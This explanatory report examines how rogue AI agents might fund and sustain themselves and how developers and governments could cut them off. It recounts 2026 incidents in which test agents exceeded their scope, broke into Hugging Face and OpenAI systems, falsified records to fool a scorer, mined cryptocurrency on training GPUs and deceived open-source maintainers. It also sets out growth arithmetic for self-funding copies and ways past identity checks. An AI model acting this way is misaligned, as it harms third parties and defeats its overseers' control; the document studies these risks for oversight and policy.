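An agent could get money without customers by stealing it. *Smart contracts* are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically, so a flaw in one can let a stranger take the money. In a December 2025 study for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested in simulation how much AI agents could take this way. Three models took up to $4.6 million in total from contracts that real attackers had already robbed. This result doesn't show whether the thefts would have been profitable, because the researchers had chosen contracts they knew to be vulnerable.

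They also ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Having GPT-5 check them all cost $3,476, an average of $1.22 each. The agent found two flaws worth a total of $3,694, for a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw. With only two finds, making a profit depended on luck. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500, so if the agent had missed the smaller one, it would have lost nearly $1,000.

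The margin is likely to improve as models become more efficient. Over four generations of Claude models, the number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70 percent. If checking the 2,849 contracts had cost 70 percent less, the profit would have been about $2,650. But the money in a contract can only be taken once, and agents have competitors. In reality, outsiders got to both contracts. One rescued the money at risk, and another stole about $1,000 four days after the agent found the flaw.

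This kind of theft doesn't require a bank's approval, and a thief can spend the proceeds at any host that accepts cryptocurrency. The agent in the study still depended on OpenAI to run GPT-5. To do without such a provider, an agent would need an open-weight model capable enough to find the flaws.

### Whose money is in the wallet

A secret key controls a cryptocurrency wallet, so software can hold one without a bank account or an identity check. But having money in a wallet does not show that an agent can support itself. Researchers gave the first EternalSeedBox node its €10,000, and Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000. An agent that doesn't earn enough to cover its costs will need more from its donors when that money runs out.

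A rise in the price of a currency can also look like earnings. The €10,000 given to EternalSeedBox was 0.2 bitcoin at an assumed price of €50,000 per bitcoin. If the price had doubled, the same coins would have paid for twice as many server-days, even if the fleet had sold nothing. A fall in the price could also shut down a fleet.

People may also pay an agent because it is a curiosity. The anonymous website Running Unattended, in *A business with nobody at the desk*, describes itself as a company run by an AI agent. A person opened the accounts and gave the agent a prepaid card and a $100 budget. The agent sells a $39 guide to running an agent the same way, so buyers would be paying partly for the experiment itself. It had made no sales by the end of its second day, and according to its log, a similar AI-run business still reported no revenue after about 200 days. Even if such a business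 succeeded, its income would be a poor guide to what a hundred copies could earn, because they would no longer be a novelty.

### When copies would multiply

A simple formula shows what an agent would have to earn for its copies to multiply. The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose each copy earns *r* dollars an hour and costs *c* dollars an hour to run, starting a new copy costs *s* dollars, and hosts or the authorities shut down a share *d* of the copies every hour. The number of copies then grows at an hourly rate of

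(r − c) / s − d.

If each copy of an agent earns $2.00 an hour, costs $1.50 an hour to run and needs $100 to start another, then without shutdowns the number of copies grows by 0.50 / 100 = 0.5 percent an hour. It doubles in about 139 hours, or just under six days. Shutting down 0.5 percent of the copies an hour would stop the growth. At that rate a copy would survive for 200 hours on average, so hosts could take about eight days to find each one.

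The formula assumes that the copies reinvest all their profit immediately, which means pooling it. A copy that saved alone would need 200 hours to collect $100, so the population would double every 200 hours instead of every 139. Shutting down about 0.35 percent of the copies an hour would be enough to stop the growth. A sudden suspension may also destroy a copy's savings. An EternalSeedBox node can send its Bitcoin elsewhere when its lease is about to run out, but if it loses its server first, it loses the Bitcoin too.

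Keeping money in reserve also slows growth. In the EternalSeedBox run with income, nodes with low caution started copies about 50 percent faster than cautious ones while the income lasted. The cautious nodes did not survive the pauses in income any better, perhaps because the pauses were short.

The result depends heavily on the cost of compute. A single A100, enough for a small model such as Qwen3.6-27B, rents for one or two dollars an hour. If each copy earns $2.00 an hour, the number of copies doubles in about 70 hours when the GPU costs $1.00 an hour and never doubles when it costs $2.00. A large model such as Kimi K3 needs three machines with eight H100s each. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the three machines cost $48 an hour. The table shows how much an agent would have to earn to pay for its model without starting any copies.

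| What the agent uses | Cost per hour | Earnings needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| A small model on one A100 | $1 to $2 | $8,760 to $17,520 |
| A commercial model, at Luna's rate of use | about $5.50 | about $48,000 |
| Kimi K3 on 24 rented H100s | $48 | about $420,000 |

Agents that shared the Kimi K3 machines could split the bill, but a small model is much cheaper for an agent on its own. The businesses that lost money, however, used some of the best models available, and a small model would probably run them worse.

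The formula also assumes that each copy earns the same amount, however many copies there are. The researchers built the same assumption into the EternalSeedBox simulation by increasing total income as the number of nodes rose. Real copies selling the same service would compete with each other. Suppose each additional copy lowers every copy's earnings by a tenth of a cent an hour. Once there are 500 copies, each one's earnings fall from $2.00 to $1.50 an hour, and growth stops even if nobody shuts any down. Copies that steal face the same limit, since a second copy checking the same smart contracts would find nothing left to take.

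For the real businesses of 2026, *r* − *c* was negative, so they would not have grown even if nobody had shut any of them down. Falling compute prices will reduce *c*, but they can't make a business like Luna's shop profitable, because its other costs exceed its sales. They would help most in work where compute is nearly the whole cost, such as searching for flaws in software or writing fraudulent emails. An agent could also steal compute instead of paying for it, as unauthorised cryptocurrency miners do.

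### Hiring people

An agent with money can pay people to do tasks that need a body or a legal identity. Luna found contractors and painters for the shop, advertised jobs and interviewed the applicants. It relies on its staff to stock the shelves, open the door and watch for shoplifters. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents that ran its vending machines could ask the company to order goods or restock the machines for a fee. Claudius tried to hire an Anthropic employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

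Identity checks could work the same way. Every model failed the one in RepliBench, but a person can pass such a check with their own documents. Suppose only one person in a hundred would open an account for an unknown client in return for a fee. If an agent asks 300 people and they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent.

The agent still depends on people for the identity check, but refusals by the other 299 don't affect it.

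Someone who agrees to open a bank account for an agent in their own name may have a good deal of leverage afterwards. They can close the account or keep the money, and an agent without a legal identity can't sue. The agent could limit the damage by spreading its money over several account holders, though it would have to pay all of them. The bank can also freeze an account, whoever opened it, and laws on identity checks may require the bank to investigate.

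Helpers also make copies more expensive. If an agent has to pay someone $50 to pass an identity check for each new copy, starting a copy costs $150 instead of $100, and growth in the illustration falls from 0.5 to 0.33 percent an hour.

Andon Labs is the legal employer of the people who work for Luna. Etailment reports that the company has had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. A rogue agent would have no such company behind it, so its workers would have nobody to complain to or sue. It would also have good reason to hide that it is an AI. Workers who think their client is a person can't refuse to work for a rogue agent, either alone or with others.

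## The Hugging Face breach and other resources taken without permission

An agent that can't earn enough to rent computers could use ones that someone else pays for. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the public library of models, and used other people's computers, accounts and storage along the way. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. The most important question for outside leverage is whether the models ever ran on machines that OpenAI did not control.

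### A test that some agents could not pass

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its customers can.

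According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave messages for each other on a server that supplied software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about

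(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They did not expect this to be enough, because the published version of ExploitGym also checks how an agent obtained its flag. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to copy, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The version OpenAI used did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

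Few of the agents launched ever found the message board. METR looked at 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began and found that more than 90 percent took part. Some refused, including one quoted by OpenAI that called the activity clearly unethical and left.

### What the agents took

The agents took computing power, storage, logins and data, but no money as far as the reports show. These resources belonged to several owners, each of whom could have cut the agents off from a different part of the operation.

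| Resource | What the agents used it for | Who could have withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| A container rented from the cloud company Modal | Running code and passing on requests | The customer who rented it, or Modal |
| 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face | Running commands and collecting more logins | Hugging Face |
| 14 Hugging Face logins that were exposed online | Uploading files under other people's names | The account holders or Hugging Face |
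| A user's storage account at a company that OpenAI does not name | Keeping files and stolen credentials | The account holder or the company |
| The computation that ran the models | Planning and directing everything else | OpenAI |

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also took private data from CyberGym, a related test, and copied some of it into public datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported finding no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

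*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions in the attack between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of about 160 an hour. Hugging Face used open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, to decipher the agents' encrypted files.

People had made the attack easier. OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, though not this software, and had switched off the safeguards it applies to its commercial products. It had also unintentionally given some of them tasks they could not complete. The first logins were already exposed on the internet. But no person chose Hugging Face as a target or directed the attack, and METR found that agents joined in even though they recognised it was outside their task.

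### Eight days before anyone at OpenAI stopped the test

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It disclosed the attack three days later without naming OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its internal systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff began stopping the test at 17:37, eight days after the agents had first run a command on a Hugging Face machine. Between the alert and the first stops, agents in the test took over a machine in OpenAI's research environment and created a new administrator account. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some logins that the agents had collected, and Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the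 OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange was how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, heavy use by the agents knocked out the package server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

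OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company improved the system's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened.

OpenAI therefore had as much power over these agents as a supplier can have, but for more than a week it did not know about the attack and so did not use that power to stop it. Hugging Face acted first, although it controlled only a few of the resources.

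### Where the models were running

The agents ran ordinary programs on other people's machines. On the Hugging Face workers, for example, a small program checked for a new command every five seconds, carried out any it found and uploaded the result. The models that wrote the commands were running in OpenAI's tests. If OpenAI had stopped those tests, the program would have kept running but received no new commands.

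OpenAI's report does not mention any weights leaving its control, but it does not explicitly rule this out. On the public evidence, no model ran on outside compute, and OpenAI could have ended the attack at any point by stopping its own machines.

The way the attack faded supports this conclusion. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. By that morning, all the central coordinators it had identified were gone. Nobody had decided to stop the attack, but activity against Hugging Face dropped, partly because the agents had found little that helped them with the scoring and partly because OpenAI's computers had stopped running many of them.

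The public relies mainly on OpenAI's account of the following week, when the agents had the most control over its systems. On 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets. METR and its partner, Redwood Research, had agreed to investigate events only up to 13 July. They also could not run the internal model, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its own findings. Readers commenting on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected to its narrow scope and to METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records.

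Stopping the models would not have reversed everything they had done. Hugging Face still had to replace the stolen logins, and the agents had left keys and code on OpenAI's package server. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found this material and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts models had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding the cluster.

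OpenAI also took several days to find every running copy of the internal model and its close relatives. It believed it had shut down the whole family by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. Even a developer that owns every copy has to keep track of them to switch them all off.

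### Mining cryptocurrency on the developer's GPUs

While researchers at Alibaba were training the ROME agent, it diverted some of the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, although its tasks did not call for this. The cloud provider's firewall flagged the unusual network traffic.

ROME depended on compute that Alibaba could withhold by ending the training run. It was already running on suitable hardware, so it did not need to find a new machine or open an account. It also did not have to pay for the hardware, so its running cost *c* in the growth formula for self-funding agents is zero, and even a few cents an hour of mining income is profit. But an agent can keep this up only until the owner notices, and mining tends to attract attention because the software has to contact other computers to report its results.

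The firewall flagged ROME's traffic without identifying its purpose. A supplier can likewise flag any customer whose traffic looks suspicious, but an agent that rented a server and used it for ordinary web requests would be much harder to detect.

### Accounts and help obtained by deception

In July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 percent). Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reported that the models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that they tried to trick people into adding malicious code to an open-source project. According to Fortune (2026), agents running on Mythos also created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then erased the evidence.

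Those agents were trying to get accounts and people's cooperation. The open-source project's maintainers could refuse the code, and the websites' operators could close the fake profiles, but only if they realised something was wrong.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own records and found similar cases. Sophos' *When AI doesnt know the target is real* reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems. The earliest, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. METR has also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

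### Breaking out without escaping

Headlines about these incidents often used "escape" for quite different events. In October 2026, Oliver Sourbut distinguished between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration. In the ordinary senses of these terms, an agent breaks out when it gets past the limits of the environment its developer put it in, and breaks in when it gains access to someone else's system. Full escape requires the model to keep running somewhere its developer cannot switch it off. Infiltration means gaining a lasting, hidden position inside an organisation.

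The OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. They came close to infiltration, because they created administrator accounts that would outlast a single run and had access to parts of Hugging Face's systems for about two days before it shut them out. On the evidence OpenAI has published, they did not achieve full escape. The three break-ins that Anthropic found also fall short of full escape, because gaining access to a company's systems does not move a model there.

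The GPUs that ROME misused for mining were already part of its training environment, so it did not need to break into anything. An agent could do a lot of this kind of misuse without moving closer to full escape.

An agent could also escape without its weights by running its software on another company's model. On 12 July, the OpenAI agents obtained dozens of keys to other companies' online services, though OpenAI does not say which services. If any of the keys gave access to an AI model, an agent could in principle have set up a copy of its software on an outside machine and used that model to run it. Stopping OpenAI's computers would not have stopped that copy. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that an agent tried this.

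### What the developers withheld afterwards

After the breach, AI companies withheld compute from their models several times. Most of these pauses affected *reinforcement learning* (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. OpenAI's investigation found that RL had sometimes rewarded the internal model for cheating and for probing its surroundings.

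| Developer | What it withheld | When | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack | From 25 July | No end announced, and OpenAI encrypted the weights |
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Yes |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | On hold until 28 August | Yes |
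| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier RL environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Announced by 25 September | No date set |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Release shelved |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the August measures came at significant cost and delayed the company's research. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after the post.

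The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training in September after another containment failure, in which an agent in a training run on 20 September got past the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

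Pausing training did not stop existing copies. OpenAI's September statement went further by covering *inference with tools*, the use of a finished model as an agent. Shelving a release keeps customers from using thousands of copies on systems the developer cannot see, but it does not withhold anything from the model itself.

The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop its own models when it wants to, but weaker evidence that it will keep doing so, because developers also depend on the models. OpenAI earns its income from them and would lose customers to its rivals during a long pause. OpenAI's longest completed RL pause lasted a few weeks. The companies also paused voluntarily, so the pauses don't show whether a government could order a shutdown.

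### Did the agents try to keep themselves running?

The breach can be read as a reassuring sign that people outside an AI system have leverage over it. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days and took over machines at two companies, yet they depended entirely on computers that OpenAI could turn off. The attack faded when their runs ended, and the activity stopped when staff stopped the test on 19 July. A cybersecurity expert at Loughborough University, quoted in *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, argued that capability is not the same as intent. He blamed careless engineers and a system that did what it had been told to do.

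METR's findings count against his last point. OpenAI had told the agents to attack a particular program, and many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope before attacking it anyway. But he may be right that the agents didn't want to escape. An engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it explored what it could do.

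METR's evidence suggests that the agents put their scores ahead of staying in operation. They repeatedly ran experiments to gather information for the others, even though doing so could ruin their own chances of finishing their tasks. Some agents looked for others with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Some of the volunteers crashed or ended their own runs, so an agent intent on surviving would have had little reason to agree.

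The agents also took few steps to keep people from shutting them down. Many researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined contained falsified entries. But in every case METR saw, their stated reason was to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

So the off switch worked against agents that were not trying to escape it. They had internet access, stolen logins and control of outside machines, but they used these to find out how a test was scored. It is unknown whether they could have moved a working model out of OpenAI's systems. The internal model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the reports do not say whether any machine the agents took over could have run it. Palisade's agents had an easier task because their target machines had suitable GPUs and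 almost no defences.

Agents can leave lasting problems behind even if none of them is trying to survive. The first agent on the message board named a successor, and the notes, tools and keys that agents left there remained useful after their runs had ended. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July were running on a different model and benefited from work that others had done days earlier. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* calls the incident the clearest warning shot so far. That is a fair description of the agents' capability, since they got through the defences of two companies with strong technical staff.

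The likelihood of such behaviour depends heavily on the setting. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. That is reassuring about commercial products, but the user of an open-weight model chooses its instructions and could tell it to preserve itself.

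## Identity checks, chip tracking and shutdown plans

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because it controlled the computers running the models. When a copy of an open-weight model runs on a rented server, only the host has that control, and it may not know what it is hosting. Governments can gain more control by requiring sellers to identify their customers, tracking chips, and giving officials the power to order a shutdown. Most such measures were still proposals in late 2026, and the main rule in force was aimed at Chinese companies, not rogue agents.

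### Why compute is easier to police than most goods

The production of advanced AI chips depends on a few companies, chiefly Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so rules for a handful of firms can cover nearly every chip before anyone buys it. The US Commerce Department already regulates chips at this stage. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that a factory needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the company that designed them has approved or authorised status.

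Chips are also physical objects, so people cannot copy them as they can model weights. A large cluster is hard to hide because it needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity.

Most of the large clusters have been in the United States. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, said American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were doing most of their training and inference there. But in the same discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Chinese companies were using much of the Malaysian capacity.

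Because of this concentration, a company that needs a large cluster is easier to police than an agent that needs one machine. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so three gigawatts would power up to 300,000 such servers, before allowing for cooling.

### Identity checks for people who rent compute

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), carried out a 2021 executive order about cyberattacks. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the government would have approved each company's identification programme in advance. Cloud companies and their resellers would also have had to report deals that could help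 a foreign customer train a large AI model for use in cyberattacks.

Such checks would make it harder for an agent to stop depending on one host by moving to another, at least if the new host is American. But the proposal to require them had still not been enacted in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The department does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn the proposal since.

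The rule that did take effect, on 19 November 2026, has a narrower purpose. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. Those countries include Russia, Iran and North Korea. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 chips.

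US law restricted selling advanced chips to China but did not clearly cover renting them out over the internet, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief. The department regulated rentals by attaching conditions to the chips. Under the new rule, a data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it starts providing that much computing power to a restricted company. Data centres already providing it have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

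The rule also gives data centres a reason to know their customers. Suppliers have to ask data centres about those customers, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if a data centre won't answer, the supplier is treated as knowing about a forbidden use. A data centre that keeps no customer records could therefore have trouble buying more chips. This is a way to enforce identity checks abroad, where American officials can't inspect every data centre. For now, suppliers have to ask who owns the customer, not whether the customer is a person.

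The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over the rental itself. The House of Representatives had passed it by late November but the Senate had not, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The IAPS brief warns that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

### Checking where a chip is

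The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before export. The House Rules Committee (2025) published a version that gives the Commerce Department a year to introduce the requirement. Another draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepts several methods, including regular inspections, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and "ping-based" checks.

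In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip can be at most

200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres away.

A reply after 8 milliseconds puts the chip within 800 kilometres. It is probably closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. Someone who has moved the chip can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby. The check depends on the chip proving its identity, usually with a secret key. If someone disconnected a smuggled chip, the missing reply would reveal a problem but not the chip's location.

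*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated the technique on existing hardware, Nvidia's H100s. Nvidia has also built software that can report a chip's location, but customers choose whether to install it.

A House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By November the Senate had added it to the annual defence bill, along with a measure on sales of chipmaking equipment and one that would give Congress more oversight of chip exports. The Trump administration had commented on the measures without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls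 in defense bill* (2026). Congressional leaders agreed in early December to keep all three in the final bill, which Congress had yet to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Location checks could keep chips from reaching hosts that ignore every other rule, which would leave an agent with fewer alternative suppliers. But they would not show who is using a chip or what it is running, so a server that an agent has rented or broken into would pass the check as long as nobody had moved it. The requirement also applies only to exports, so it would miss chips that buyers abroad already own and chips that never leave the United States.

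### Turning off a rogue AI

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, an October report from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly. President Trump, by contrast, has said of rogue AI that people "always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*).

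Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating steps for responding. People first have to notice the problem. The developer or cloud company can then disconnect the system or cancel its passwords, the developer can shut down the model, and the data centre's operator can shut down the building. If they fail or refuse, the government can try to make network companies disconnect the site or, as a last resort, have it cut off from the electricity grid.

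Cutting the grid connection may not stop the machines, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events in which they lost their connection. If the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic option is a court order, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown will probably fail if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. In Palisade's chain of copies, each step took about 54 minutes, though on deliberately weak machines.

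The power to shut down an AI system does not remove any of the ways the system could stop depending on compute and infrastructure that people provide, and it has to take effect before the system uses one of them. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced on 23 July 2026, would give the Department of Homeland Security such a power. Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill concerns cases in which a model carries out a risky action its developer did not intend. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems and report incidents within 15 days. The article adds that the department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and that companies could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In late November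 the bill was still in committee.

The bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Its 15-day reporting deadline is also nearly twice the eight days OpenAI took to step in.

The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The developers of these systems can already switch them off. A rogue agent running an open-weight model would have no such operator to receive a shutdown order.

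Other governments have not gone much further. In September, California's governor ordered a panel of experts to study kill switches, about two years after vetoing a bill that would have required them, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). The same month, the British government rejected a proposal for a last-resort shutdown power. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

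These plans assume that somebody knows where the system is running. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options the United States could use alone and at short notice if a catastrophically dangerous AI had already spread around the world. He judged none of them likely to be reliable.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the field would reach about 50,000 volts per metre. It would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components. Inside a windowless building with metal siding, the field would be only a tenth as strong, and many data centres may have shielding like this. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres.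 The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Other nuclear powers might mistake these for an attack, and the damage to electricity grids could hurt people more than the AI.

Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread but wouldn't remove it. One method is to shut down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its main servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. If all the main servers shut down, most names would stop working after about a day, when stored copies of the address records expired. But software can use the numerical addresses directly, so the shutdown might cause more trouble for people than for the AI. Another method is for the largest networks to stop announcing routes for traffic, but many of those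 networks are outside American control. In either case, people would have to find and delete the copies of the AI without using the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI programs that would hunt down the rogue system or take up the computing power it needs. He calls this speculative and warns that people could lose control of these programs too.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and notes that they would do less damage if people could identify the targets. Finding an agent's servers therefore matters more than having a dramatic way to destroy them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants in an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents saw working out who was behind the attack as a key need, because other countries' responses would depend on it.

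### Would anyone notice one rented server?

Suppose an agent rents one server with eight H100s and runs a model such as Qwen3.6-27B on it. The agent pays on time and does not use the server to attack anyone. The table shows what each measure would do if it worked as designed.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it notice the renter? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks proposed in 2024 | Not in force | Only if the host is American and the customer is foreign |
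| Rule on remote access to chips | In force | No, because the server has about 1 percent of the computing power that triggers it |
| Chip location checks | Awaiting a final vote | No, because the server is where it should be |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | No, because it applies to operators of large commercial systems |
| Cutting the power | No fast legal route | No, because someone has to find the server first |

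Under the November rule, even a company from a restricted country could rent 93 of these servers from one data centre without reaching the threshold of 750 GPUs. A copy of Kimi K3 running on 24 H100s would use about 3 percent of that allowance. The threshold makes sense for a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from training leading models on rented chips, but it does little about an agent that already has a model and only needs somewhere to run it.

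Identity checks are the only measure in the table designed to examine a customer this small. The agent could avoid them by using a foreign host or one that doesn't check identity. A participant in the 2024 debate reported doing this with three machines of this size. Extending the checks to every American customer would not affect foreign hosts.

A host that checks identity can still serve an agent that has stolen a customer's account, because the documents on file are genuine. In a scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, an agent creates new credentials under the billing account of a company that has already passed verification, so nobody has a complete list of what the agent can access. Checking the company's documents again would reveal nothing. The host would have to notice a change in the account's activity, or the customer would have to notice unexpected charges.

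The host therefore has the best chance of noticing the agent, whatever the law requires, because it can see payments, network traffic and complaints. A law could help by requiring hosts to investigate suspicious activity and share their findings, so that an agent banned by one host could not simply move to another. None of the measures in the table is mainly about such investigation or sharing.

### The price of cutting AI off

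People also have to be willing to cut an AI system off, and that becomes harder as they come to depend on AI. In Emerson's terms, suppliers lose some of their power advantage over the system as they come to need it, even if the system still needs them as much as ever.

How much disruption a shutdown causes depends on what people have to switch off. A host that suspends one rogue agent loses the rent for one server. Withdrawing a commercial model interrupts the work of every company that uses it, and cutting power to a data centre also affects customers who have nothing to do with AI. So reliance on AI protects a widely used model from shutdown much more than it protects an agent on its own server, unless stopping the agent requires shutting down something that many people share.

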